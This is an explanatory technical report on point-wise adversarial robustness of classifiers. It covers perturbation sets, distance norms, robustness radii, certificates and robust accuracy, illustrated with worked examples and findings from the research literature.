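# Point-wise adversarial robustness of a classifier: the perturbation set and why it depends on the input

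## Classifiers, small changes to inputs, and how distance is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning classifier's ability to give the same answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. Point-wise adversarial robustness is this ability at a single input. For a photograph, for example, an analyst specifies a set of altered versions, called the perturbation set. The classifier is robust at that photograph if it puts every version in the set in the same class as the original. Much of the research concerns neural networks that classify images, but the idea also applies to spam filters, malware detectors and other classifiers.

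### Class regions and the boundary between them

A classifier f is a function that assigns one class to every input. Each input is a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, these are the pixel brightnesses, usually rescaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white); a colour image needs three numbers per pixel. Images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 numbers each. Those in CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane, have 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Photographs from the much larger ImageNet have 150,528 at a common working size. Each image can be treated as a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the image has numbers.

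Most classifiers choose a class by computing scores. A neural network applies a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to its input, and training adjusts the multipliers (the weights) using examples whose classes people already know. The network produces one score per class, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out the usual notation in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The raw scores are called logits, and a last step called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which is why people read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it never changes the prediction. If the results are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck, the classifier predicts "cat" with 70% confidence.

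The highest-score rule divides the input space into regions, one for each predicted class. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie and one region meets another. The distance from an image x to the nearest point on this boundary is the size of the smallest change that can alter the prediction.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, studied the shape of class regions, the sets of inputs that a network assigns to the same class. They searched for paths between pairs of images that an ImageNet network put in the same class, using 1,000 pairs in each of three set-ups. They always found a path that stayed inside the region, even when one end was random noise that they had nudged into the class. They checked the paths only at sampled points, so this is good evidence that the regions are connected but not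 a proof. The regions were not convex, because mixtures of five or more images from one class usually fell outside it. Near natural images, the boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks were almost flat in most directions and sharply curved in a few.

The predicted class of a photograph x is f(x). Its true class is what the photograph shows, in practice the label a person gave it, and none of the above involves the true class. A classifier can be wrong about x and give the same wrong answer for every input near x, or it can be right about x and switch to another class a tiny distance away.

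### How adversarial examples came to light

The idea of altering an input to fool a classifier goes back to theoretical work in 1988 and two 2004 papers on linear spam filters, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They date modern methods to 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to compute how to change an input to cause an error. A gradient measures how fast a score changes with each input number, so an attacker who knows the network can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel. One group was Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), whose *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* is a 2013 paper with an open copy from 2017. They wanted a systematic way to assess the security of widely used classifiers before deployment.

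The other group came to the problem from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network put x + r in that class while keeping every pixel within its legal range. They could not solve this exactly, so they used an approximate optimiser, which succeeded on every image they tried in every network they studied. They called the resulting images "adversarial examples", which gave the problem its name. With changes that a viewer can hardly see, they made AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, classify an assortment of previously recognised pictures as "ostrich".

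In the MNIST experiments, two small networks had error rates of 1.64% and 1.54% on ordinary test images. Adversarial changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced both networks' accuracy on the training images to 0%. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in either network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on at most 5% of images. When the noise was so strong that the digits were hardly readable, the networks still classified about half of them correctly.

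Adversarial examples computed against one network can also fool another trained on different data, so they are not an accident of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. When the perturbations were enlarged to size 0.1, adversarial examples computed against a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second half 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

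All of these changes happen at test time, to the input of a trained classifier. This report does not cover poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data or the model during training.

Szegedy and colleagues pictured adversarial examples as sitting in rare "pockets" of the input space, and others put them down to the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite: linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough. Their argument is short. Take a classifier with two classes that multiplies each input number by a weight, adds everything up, and decides by whether the total is positive. Write w for the list of weights and η for the change to the input. Then

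w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η,

so the change moves the score by w · η. Suppose the attacker may alter each of the n numbers by at most ε. The best choice is to move every one by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative (or the reverse, to lower the score). If the weights have average size m, the score moves by εmn. No single pixel moves more than ε, yet the total grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

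Random noise has much less effect because most of the pushes in the same sum cancel when the signs are random. With weights of equal size, the total is then typically around εm√n. For an MNIST image, the attacker's signs are therefore about √784 = 28 times as effective as random ones. For an ImageNet photograph, the factor is close to 390. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to boundaries whose curvature is small enough, where random noise has to be about √n times as large as the distance to the boundary before it changes the class.

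Goodfellow and colleagues tried the linear attack on a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people could still read the digits easily because MNIST images are nearly pure black and white. For neural networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the training loss and shifted each pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign at that pixel. They named this the fast gradient sign method, and it gave an error rate of 89.4% on one MNIST network. Training on such examples, now known as adversarial training, reduced that to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86% or 90%, depending on the kind of noise.

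The arithmetic of the linear account is more settled than how much it explains. Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial changes lean heavily towards the few directions in which the boundary curves, which a purely linear picture would not predict. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the set of inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence. By one measure of effective dimension, this set spread over roughly 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while the natural images of a class spread over about ten. A set that spreads over so many dimensions is bound to pass close to almost any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to be more robust. This is a correlation, backed by a calculation in a toy model,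 but it fits the observation that, for an ordinary network, nearly every other class lies within a short distance of any image.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal the problem

The standard way to judge a classifier is to hold back some labelled examples during training and count how many it gets right. This checks f only at the held-back points. A network can classify them all correctly and still have a decision boundary very close to each one. Collecting more photographs will not help much, because cameras do not produce pictures in which every pixel has moved in the direction that pushes one particular network toward an error. Adding noise to the test images fails for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues compared a network with good test results to a Potemkin village, because it works well on naturally occurring data but can fail on other inputs.

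The class scores of ordinary neural networks change continuously with the input, so an image whose top score strictly beats the others has a neighbourhood in which the predicted class does not change. The size of this neighbourhood is what matters, and it is tiny for these networks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely improbable yet dense, like the rational numbers, with one near virtually every test image. The comparison is not literally true, because the class stays the same within each of these neighbourhoods.

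The gap is clear on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. An ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% when a standard set of attacks may shift each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. After a decade of work on defences, the top entry scores 93.68% on the unaltered images and 73.71% under attack, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images when attacked. Robustness also tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. On the same task, Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on these images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

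### Four distances, worked out on three pixels

To call a change to an input small, we need a way to measure its size. For example, suppose a grey image has three pixels with brightnesses 50, 120 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and we change them to 53, 116 and 200. The change is δ = (3, −4, 0), and there are four common ways to measure its size.

| Distance | What it measures | In levels from 0 to 255 | On the scale from 0 to 1 |
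|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | how many pixels changed | 2 | 2 |
| l1 | the sizes of the changes, added up | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 | 7/255 ≈ 0.027 |
| l2 | straight-line distance | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 | 5/255 ≈ 0.020 |
| l-infinity | the largest single change | 4 | 4/255 ≈ 0.016 |

The l1 and l2 distances are cases of one formula, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 1 and p = 2. As p grows, the largest term dominates the sum and the formula approaches the l-infinity distance. Doubling every change doubles these three distances but leaves l0 unchanged, so l0 is not a norm, the mathematical term for a proper measure of length. It does satisfy the triangle inequality (the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route), because two successive changes together cannot alter more pixels than the sum of what each alters alone. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) mistakenly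 says that l0 is not a norm because it violates this inequality.

Each distance suits a different kind of tampering. An attacker limited in l0 may change a few pixels by any amount, while one limited in l-infinity may change every pixel slightly. The l2 distance lies between these and can stay small when many pixels each change slightly. Szegedy and colleagues used l2, and the changes of 0.058 per pixel that defeated one of their MNIST networks amount to an l2 distance of about 0.058 × √784 ≈ 1.6. Goodfellow and colleagues used l-infinity. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these distances matches human perception exactly.

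The points within a fixed distance of x form a norm ball centred on x, and that distance is its radius. For the three-pixel image, the l2 ball is round, the l-infinity ball is a cube, and the l1 ball is an octahedron (two square pyramids joined at the base). For any change, the l-infinity distance is at most the l2 distance, which is at most the l1 distance (4, 5 and 7 above). At equal radius, the octahedron therefore fits inside the round ball, which fits inside the cube.

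### What a radius of 8/255 allows

An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives the scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 in l-infinity means that every value may change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, but a value of 3 may only become anything from 0 to 11, because values can't go below 0. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image may change independently. With up to 17 options for each, the ball around one image contains up to 17^3072 storable images, a number with 3,780 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

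This radius is a convention. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet from earlier work, which had picked radii small enough that the true class should not change anywhere in the ball. Ordinary networks can fail at much smaller radii. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a one-level shift that no viewer could detect.

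At 8 levels the changes are easier to spot, at least for software. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detection algorithms almost perfectly identified images altered by the leaderboard's standard attacks.

Radii measured in different norms can't be compared directly. Croce and colleagues also rank CIFAR-10 networks at an l2 radius of 0.5, which is numerically much larger than the l-infinity radius of 8/255 ≈ 0.031. A perturbation of l2 size 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values changes each by only about 2.3 levels, but concentrated on one value it changes that value by 127 levels, far outside the l-infinity ball. A corner of the l-infinity ball, where every value has changed by the full 8 levels, lies at an l2 distance of about 1.74, outside the l2 ball. Neither ball therefore contains the other, and a network that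 gives the same answer throughout one may still change its answer within the other.

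## Stating the property at a single input

A norm ball is one way to choose the altered versions of an input, but the definition of robustness works for any other choice too. Let X be the domain, meaning all the inputs the classifier may receive. A map U takes each input x to a set U(x) of inputs in X, the perturbation set of x. The classifier f is point-wise robust at x if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' in U(x).

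Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, state the property in this form, with a separate region U(x) for each input x. For the property to hold at x, all of U(x) must lie inside the class region that contains x.

The map U can be almost anything. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that U(x) is never empty. U(x) could be a ball around a photograph or a list of ten misspelled versions of an email. They prove that for any such map and any family of classifiers with finite VC dimension, a learner with enough training examples can nearly match the robust performance of the family's best member, although it may have to output a classifier from outside the family. VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a family is.

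### What each part of the definition does

Most of the difficulty comes from having to check every x' in the perturbation set. A single x' in another class refutes the claim, but testing a million points without finding one does not prove it if the set contains more. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, describe this problem for someone who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its answers. One query shows whether the classifier gets a labelled input right, but finding out whether that input is vulnerable may take many more, and for some simple families of classifiers no fixed number is enough.

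Replacing "every" with "nearly every" gives a weaker property. *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* (Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen, 2021) defines a basic measure of this kind, the probability that a random perturbation of x keeps x's class. A probability of 0.999 still allows adversarial examples, which random noise rarely hits. A probability of exactly 1 means that every perturbation keeps the class if the classifier picks the highest of several continuous scores, because any point where another class scores strictly highest is surrounded by points in that class, and random perturbations land among them with positive probability.

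A classifier can be highly confident at x without being robust there. Suppose a classifier with one input t answers "A" when the score 1,000 × cos(100πt) is positive and "B" otherwise. At t = 0 the score is at its maximum of 1,000, but it falls to zero at t = 0.005 and to −1,000 at t = 0.01. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves more generally that an input can have a very large margin over the other classes and a very small training loss while the classifier is highly unstable around it.

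Ashtiani and colleagues also assume that x itself belongs to U(x). The requirement f(x') = f(x) is the same either way, since it always holds at x' = x, but the assumption matters when predictions are compared with true classes. If U(x) left out x, a classifier could get x wrong and every altered version right, so its accuracy under attack could exceed its ordinary accuracy. With x included, the smallest possible set is x alone, and every classifier is robust over that set. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on networks with robustness guarantees, expresses this in terms of radii by stating that every classifier is 0-robust at every point. A claim that a classifier is robust is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the set.

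The domain X also limits the perturbation set. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, count a change δ only if x + δ is still in X, since the classifier doesn't need to predict anything outside it. In an all-black image, for example, pixel values can only increase, so a cube of l-infinity radius 8/255 keeps only half its width in every dimension. The analyst must also decide whether pixel values in X can be any real number from 0 to 1 or only the 256 storable levels. Robustness over the real numbers implies robustness over the stored levels, but the reverse can fail, because the predicted class might change only at values between two levels.

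The predicted class must stay constant, but the scores can change. If softmax gives 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck at x, and 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 at x', the prediction is "cat" both times. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) writes the property as a pair, a region and a class, and requires that class to have the strictly highest score throughout the region. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) lists Lipschitz robustness as a separate definition, which requires the outputs to change by at most a constant L times the change in the input. Neither property guarantees the other. Even if the outputs change slowly, the predicted class changes within the region if x is close enough to the decision boundary, and the outputs can change a lot while the same class keeps the highest score.

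### Sets that move with the input and sets that change with it

In the simplest case, the analyst fixes a set S of displacements once and adds each of them to x:

U(x) = x + S = {x + δ : δ in S}.

Suppose S allows each pixel's brightness to change by up to 8 levels. For a three-pixel image (50, 120, 200), the ranges are 42–58, 112–128 and 192–208. For (100, 100, 100), all three ranges are 92–108. The two sets contain different images, so U(x) already depends on x. Changing x moves the set but doesn't change its size or shape, unless the edge of the domain cuts part of it off.

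The location matters because the set has to extend from x in every direction that S allows. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) also considers a weaker property, which requires only that some ball of the given radius contains x and stays inside its class region. For example, suppose the class region runs from 0 to 10 on a line, the radius is 2, and x = 0. The weaker property holds because the interval from 0 to 4 is a ball of radius 2 that contains x and stays inside the region, even though any step to the left of x, however small, changes the class.

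The perturbation set depends more strongly on the input when the allowed displacements also vary with it, so that U(x) = x + S(x). Suppose every brightness may change by up to 10% of its own value. The ranges for (50, 120, 200) are now 45–55, 108–132 and 180–220, while all three ranges for (100, 100, 100) are 90–110, so the two boxes differ in shape as well as location. The rule is also asymmetric, because it allows 200 to fall to 180 but allows 180 to rise only to 198. This asymmetry matters when the classifier receives the altered input and we need to draw conclusions about the original.

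Muthukumar and colleagues define S(x) generally, as the set of every δ for which d(x, δ) ≤ ε. The threat function d measures how much the change δ threatens to alter the true class of x. If d is a norm, it depends only on δ, so every input has the same allowed changes. They argue that d should also depend on x, and use a photograph of a rose hip as an example. Two changes of equal l-infinity size both leave the rose hip recognisable. When they enlarge both changes by the same factor, one picture still shows a rose hip and the other shows a different object. If an l-infinity ball is large enough to include both enlarged changes, a robust classifier must label the different object "rose hip". A smaller ball excludes the harmless enlarged change.

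### The same prediction or the right one

The true class appears nowhere in the requirement f(x') = f(x), and many papers use a different requirement under the same name. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by what they compare with the prediction at x'. Write c(x) for the true class of x. For every x' in U(x), a definition may require:

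- f(x') = f(x), the same prediction as at x. Diochnos and colleagues call a violation a "prediction change".
- f(x') = c(x), the true class of x. They call this the "corrupted instance" definition, and Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, call it "constant in the ball".
- f(x') = c(x'), the true class of x' itself. The two papers call this "error region" and "exact in the ball".

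The name "constant in the ball" is easy to misread because it leaves out one requirement. According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), the classifier must label x correctly as well as keep its prediction constant around x. Ashtiani and colleagues likewise divide failures into those where the classifier is wrong at x and those where its prediction changes somewhere in U(x). Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri call a classifier "astute" at x when neither failure occurs.

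A machine that sorts letters by weight shows how a classifier can meet one requirement without meeting another. The correct label is "standard" for letters of up to 100 g and "heavy" for anything above that. The machine uses its own cut-off, which may differ from 100 g, and U(x) contains all weights within 5 g of x.

| Machine's cut-off | Letter x | f(x') = f(x) | f(x') = c(x) | f(x') = c(x') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
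| 110 g | 80 g | holds | holds | holds |
| 110 g | 98 g | holds | holds | fails |
| 110 g | 104 g | holds | fails | fails |
| 100 g | 98 g | fails | fails | holds |

With the cut-off at 110 g, the machine wrongly classifies the 104 g letter as "standard", but the prediction is robust because the machine gives the same answer for everything from 99 g to 109 g. With the cut-off at 100 g, the machine never makes a mistake, but its prediction for the 98 g letter is not robust because the true class, and so the prediction, changes within the set.

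The right requirement depends on what the alteration does to the letter. If the scale can be off by up to 5 g, a 98 g letter that reads as 103 g is still a standard letter, so the machine should output c(x). If the sender adds 5 g of paper, the letter really is heavy, so the machine should output c(x').

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which the requirements agree: the classifier is right at x, and the true class is the same throughout U(x). Small changes to photographs usually meet the second condition, so image researchers can often ignore the distinction. In other settings, a classifier can look very robust by one definition and fragile by the other. Suppose each input is a long string of random bits, and its true class is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1, but the classifier says "yes" only when twenty particular bits are all 1. By the formulas of Diochnos and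 colleagues, changing the classifier's prediction takes about ten bit flips on average, but reaching an input that it gets wrong takes at most three on average.

Gourdeau and colleagues give a starker example, in which the true class depends on whether the sum of some chosen bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes it. If the attacker can flip a single bit, a classifier that is right about every input therefore violates f(x') = c(x) at every input.

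Both papers prefer f(x') = c(x') because a classifier that is always right then counts as robust, but checking this condition requires the true classes of altered inputs that nobody has labelled. Comparing f(x') with c(x) requires one label per input. Comparing it with f(x) requires none, so an operator can check whether the prediction stays constant around a new input whose true class is unknown. However, a constant prediction is not evidence of a correct one. Tibo and colleagues accept this openly and postulate that robustness is separate from accuracy, so a constant classifier, such as a machine that stamps "standard" on every letter, is maximally robust at every input, whatever U is.

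### The distance to the nearest class change

When the perturbation sets are balls, one number gives the answer for every radius at once. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, define the point-wise robustness of f at x as

ρ(f, x) = inf{ε ≥ 0 : f is not robust at x over the ball of radius ε}.

Here inf, the infimum, is the largest number that no radius in the set falls below. ρ is a robustness radius, the distance from x to the nearest change of class. Bastani and colleagues measure it in l-infinity, but the definition works for any norm. The classifier is robust over every ball around x with a radius below ρ and over none with a radius above it. At exactly ρ, robustness depends on which class the classifier gives to points on the boundary. For a constant classifier, ρ is infinite.

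Robustness at an input can be measured by a radius because larger balls contain smaller ones, so a classifier can only lose robustness as the radius grows. A list of ten misspelled emails has no radius, so the classifier is either robust to the whole list or not.

For a linear classifier, simple arithmetic gives the radius. Take two inputs a and b, let the domain be the whole plane, and let the class be the sign of 3a + 4b − 5. At the point (3, 1) the score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the class is positive. It changes when a move lowers the score by 8, and the three norms make that move cheap or expensive in different ways:

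- In l2, the best direction is straight towards the boundary line. One unit of distance lowers the score by √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the radius is 8/5 = 1.6.
- In l-infinity, both inputs may move by the full amount. One unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7, and the radius is 8/7 ≈ 1.14.
- In l1, the two movements share one budget, so it is best to spend everything on b, which has the larger weight. One unit lowers the score by 4, and the radius is 8/4 = 2.

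Now suppose the analyst demands robustness over a ball of radius 1.3.

| Norm | Robustness radius | Nearest boundary point | Lowest score at radius 1.3 | Robust at 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 2 | (3, −1) | 2.8 | yes |
| l2 | 1.6 | (2.04, −0.28) | 1.5 | yes |
| l-infinity | 1.14 | (1.86, −0.14) | −1.1 | no |

All three rows use the same classifier, the same point and the number 1.3, and differ only in the shape of the set. In the l2 row, the score ranges from 1.5 to 14.5 over the ball while the class stays constant.

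*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the general formula. For the classifier sign(w · x + b), now with b as a constant, the l_p distance from x to the nearest class change is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The denominator uses the dual of the norm that measures the change: l1 for l-infinity, l-infinity for l1, and l2 for l2. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) describes the distance as the radius of the smallest ball around x that touches the boundary. In the example, each point's l1, l2 and l-infinity radii are its absolute score divided by 4, 5 and 7 respectively, so switching norms doesn't change which inputs are the most robust.

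The choice of norm can change which of two classifiers is more robust at an input. A second classifier, the sign of 5a − 7.5, ignores b. Its score at (3, 1) is 7.5, so its radius there is 7.5/5 = 1.5 in all three norms. The original classifier's radius at this point is 1.6 in l2 and 1.14 in l-infinity, so it is more robust than the second classifier in l2 but less robust in l-infinity.

Neural networks do not have a single flat boundary, so this formula does not give their radius. Bastani and colleagues expressed computing a network's exact radius as an optimisation problem and found it intractable in general.

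### The set the analyst demands and the set a proof covers

Since the exact radius is usually out of reach, methods for proving robustness often settle for a region that is certainly safe. This is the certificate set C(x), a region around x over which a proof shows the prediction to be constant. It answers a different question from U(x). The analyst chooses U(x) in advance, according to which alterations matter, while C(x) comes out of the proof and depends on the classifier. The two meet in one inclusion:

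if U(x) ⊆ C(x), then f is robust at x over U(x).

A classifier can be robust at an input even when a certificate fails to prove it. Suppose a cautious method proves an l2 radius of only 1.2 for the linear classifier at (3, 1), where the true radius is 1.6. The certificate proves robustness at radius 1. It does not prove robustness at 1.3, where the classifier is robust, or at 1.7, where it is not, so it cannot distinguish these two cases. As Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) explain in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, a certificate may report the largest radius it can prove, but the decision is usually made by comparing that radius with one fixed beforehand, and a refusal to certify does not necessarily mean that the input is vulnerable.

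*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) defines two standards for a certified radius R. It is sound if the class stays constant throughout the ball of radius R, and complete if every larger ball contains a change of class. For the linear classifier, 1.6 is both sound and complete in l2, but completeness applies only to l2 balls. The class also stays constant throughout the l1 ball of radius 1.8, since the l1 radius is 2. The l2 certificate does not prove this, because the corners of that l1 ball lie 1.8 from the centre, outside the l2 ball of radius 1.6.

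Certificate sets also vary from input to input even when the demand is fixed. At (1, 1) the same classifier has a score of 2 and an l2 radius of 0.4, so a demand of radius 1 is met at (3, 1) but not at (1, 1). "Input-dependent radius" can therefore mean either that the analyst demands more at some inputs than at others, or only that more can be proved at some inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that research communities use "robustness", "certification" and "verification" inconsistently. The tutorial uses "certificate" for the radius that a program returns, which corresponds to the size of C(x), not U(x).

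A program that computes the radius can be unsound even when its formula is correct. Jin and colleagues point out that the proofs assume exact real numbers, while computers round, so a computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one. They searched between the two radii for changes of class. On random linear classifiers, whose radius formula is exact, the search succeeded more than 50% of the time when they also used ordinary floating-point arithmetic to measure the size of the change. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably fix the problem, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic, which carries guaranteed upper and lower bounds through every step of the calculation.

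## From one input to many: robust accuracy and global robustness

Proving that a classifier is robust at one input does not prove that it is robust at others. To evaluate the whole classifier, an analyst can check many inputs and report the share that pass, which is the idea behind robust accuracy. Global robustness is stricter and requires the classifier to be robust at every input in the domain. No useful classifier can meet this requirement as stated, so researchers have proposed several weaker versions.

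### Averaging over inputs

Suppose that labelled inputs (x, y) come from a probability distribution D, where y is the true class of x. The robust accuracy of f is the probability that f is astute at x, meaning that it is right about x and its prediction is constant over U(x):

P[f(x') = y for every x' in U(x)].

Leino and Fredrikson, in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, call the share of points that pass both checks "verified-robust accuracy". Nobody knows D exactly, so researchers estimate this share by counting the passes in a test set. If the true share is 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points for a random sample of ten inputs and about half a point for a sample of 10,000.

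The letter-sorting machine from the previous section has its cut-off at 110 g instead of the correct 100 g, and its scale can again be off by up to 5 g. This example shows how robust accuracy differs from two simpler figures.

| Letter | True class | Machine's answer | Distance to cut-off | Right? | Stable within 5 g? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 g | standard | standard | 50 g | yes | yes | yes |
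| 80 g | standard | standard | 30 g | yes | yes | yes |
| 95 g | standard | standard | 15 g | yes | yes | yes |
| 98 g | standard | standard | 12 g | yes | yes | yes |
| 102 g | heavy | standard | 8 g | no | yes | no |
| 104 g | heavy | standard | 6 g | no | yes | no |
| 107 g | heavy | standard | 3 g | no | no | no |
| 112 g | heavy | heavy | 2 g | yes | no | no |
| 118 g | heavy | heavy | 8 g | yes | yes | yes |
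| 140 g | heavy | heavy | 30 g | yes | yes | yes |
| Share | | | | 70% | 80% | 60% |

The machine has an accuracy of 70%, gives stable predictions for 80% of the letters, and has a robust accuracy of 60%. The first two figures do not determine the third, which could be anywhere from 50%, if every unstable prediction were correct, to 70%, if every unstable prediction were wrong. A machine that stamps "standard" on everything would give stable predictions for all ten letters but have a robust accuracy of only 40%.

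For a neural network, the last two columns are the hard ones to fill in. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, explain that researchers usually bound robust accuracy from both sides. The upper bound is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example, since a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists. The lower bound is the share that the network classifies correctly and a prover certifies as robust. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, an attack succeeds on 35 of those, and a prover certifies 40 of the rest. The robust accuracy on these images is then between 40% and 55%. Mu and Lim warn that the gap is often substantial, and that ranking networks by the upper bound may not give the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy, particularly if some of them were trained against the same attack.

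### Robust accuracy at every radius

Robust accuracy depends on the size of the perturbation set. A robustness curve shows this dependence by plotting the share of failures against the radius:

R(ε) = P[f(x') ≠ y for some x' within distance ε of x].

Robust accuracy at radius ε is 1 − R(ε), where R(ε) is the robust error. R(ε) equals the ordinary error rate at ε = 0 and never decreases as ε grows.

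The distances in the table above are enough to draw the machine's whole curve. For comparison, a second machine has a cut-off of exactly 100 g, so it classifies every letter correctly when the scale is accurate.

| Largest scale error | Robust accuracy, cut-off 110 g | Robust accuracy, cut-off 100 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 70% | 100% |
| 5 g | 60% | 70% |
| 10 g | 50% | 50% |
| 25 g | 30% | 20% |
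| 35 g | 10% | 20% |

The second machine is better at 5 g, worse at 25 g and better again at 35 g. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* proves that such reversals can follow any pattern. For any two sets of radii with no radius in common, there are two classifiers and a data distribution for which the first classifier is more robust at every radius in one set and the second is more robust at every radius in the other.

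The same 2020 study found that the ranking of small CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy can reverse as the radius changes. At an l-infinity radius of 1/255, a network with adversarial training had 62% robust accuracy against attack, and one trained with a different robust loss had 57%. The figures were 32% and 43% at 4/255, and 8% and 27% at 8/255. Current networks do far better at 8/255, but a comparison at one radius can still mislead in the same way. The study also surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one radius.

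A curve of error against perturbation radius can also show that training was too specific to one radius. On MNIST, one network's error began to climb more steeply at about 0.1, the radius used in its training. Training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past that radius.

### Differences between training runs

Robust accuracy also varies between networks trained the same way. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to classify NASA images of Mars by whether they showed frost. Within each group, the networks differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random-number generator used in training. Training stopped when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, so ordinary accuracy was almost the same within each group, with standard deviations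 of 0.057 and 0.198 percentage points, respectively.

Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN, the program that won the annual neural-network verification competition from 2021 to 2025, on the first 100 test images of each dataset. It had five minutes per image to prove that the prediction was constant over an l-infinity ball. They also split the 100 images into two halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half did well on the other. These are some of the results:

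| Images | Radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

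On MNIST, the gap between the best and worst seeds reached 83 points. The high correlations show that these differences come from the networks, not from a lucky choice of images. However, the spread looks less extreme on a robustness curve, because seeds that differ slightly in radius can differ greatly in the share certified at one fixed radius. The mean share falls by 59 points between radii 0.006 and 0.008, so shifting a network's typical radius by about 0.001 is enough to change its share at 0.007 by nearly 30 points.

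The Mars results are harder to interpret. If each of 100 images passed or failed independently with the same probability, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5 points. Most of the Mars standard deviations are close to that, so there is little real difference between seeds that the second half of the images could confirm.

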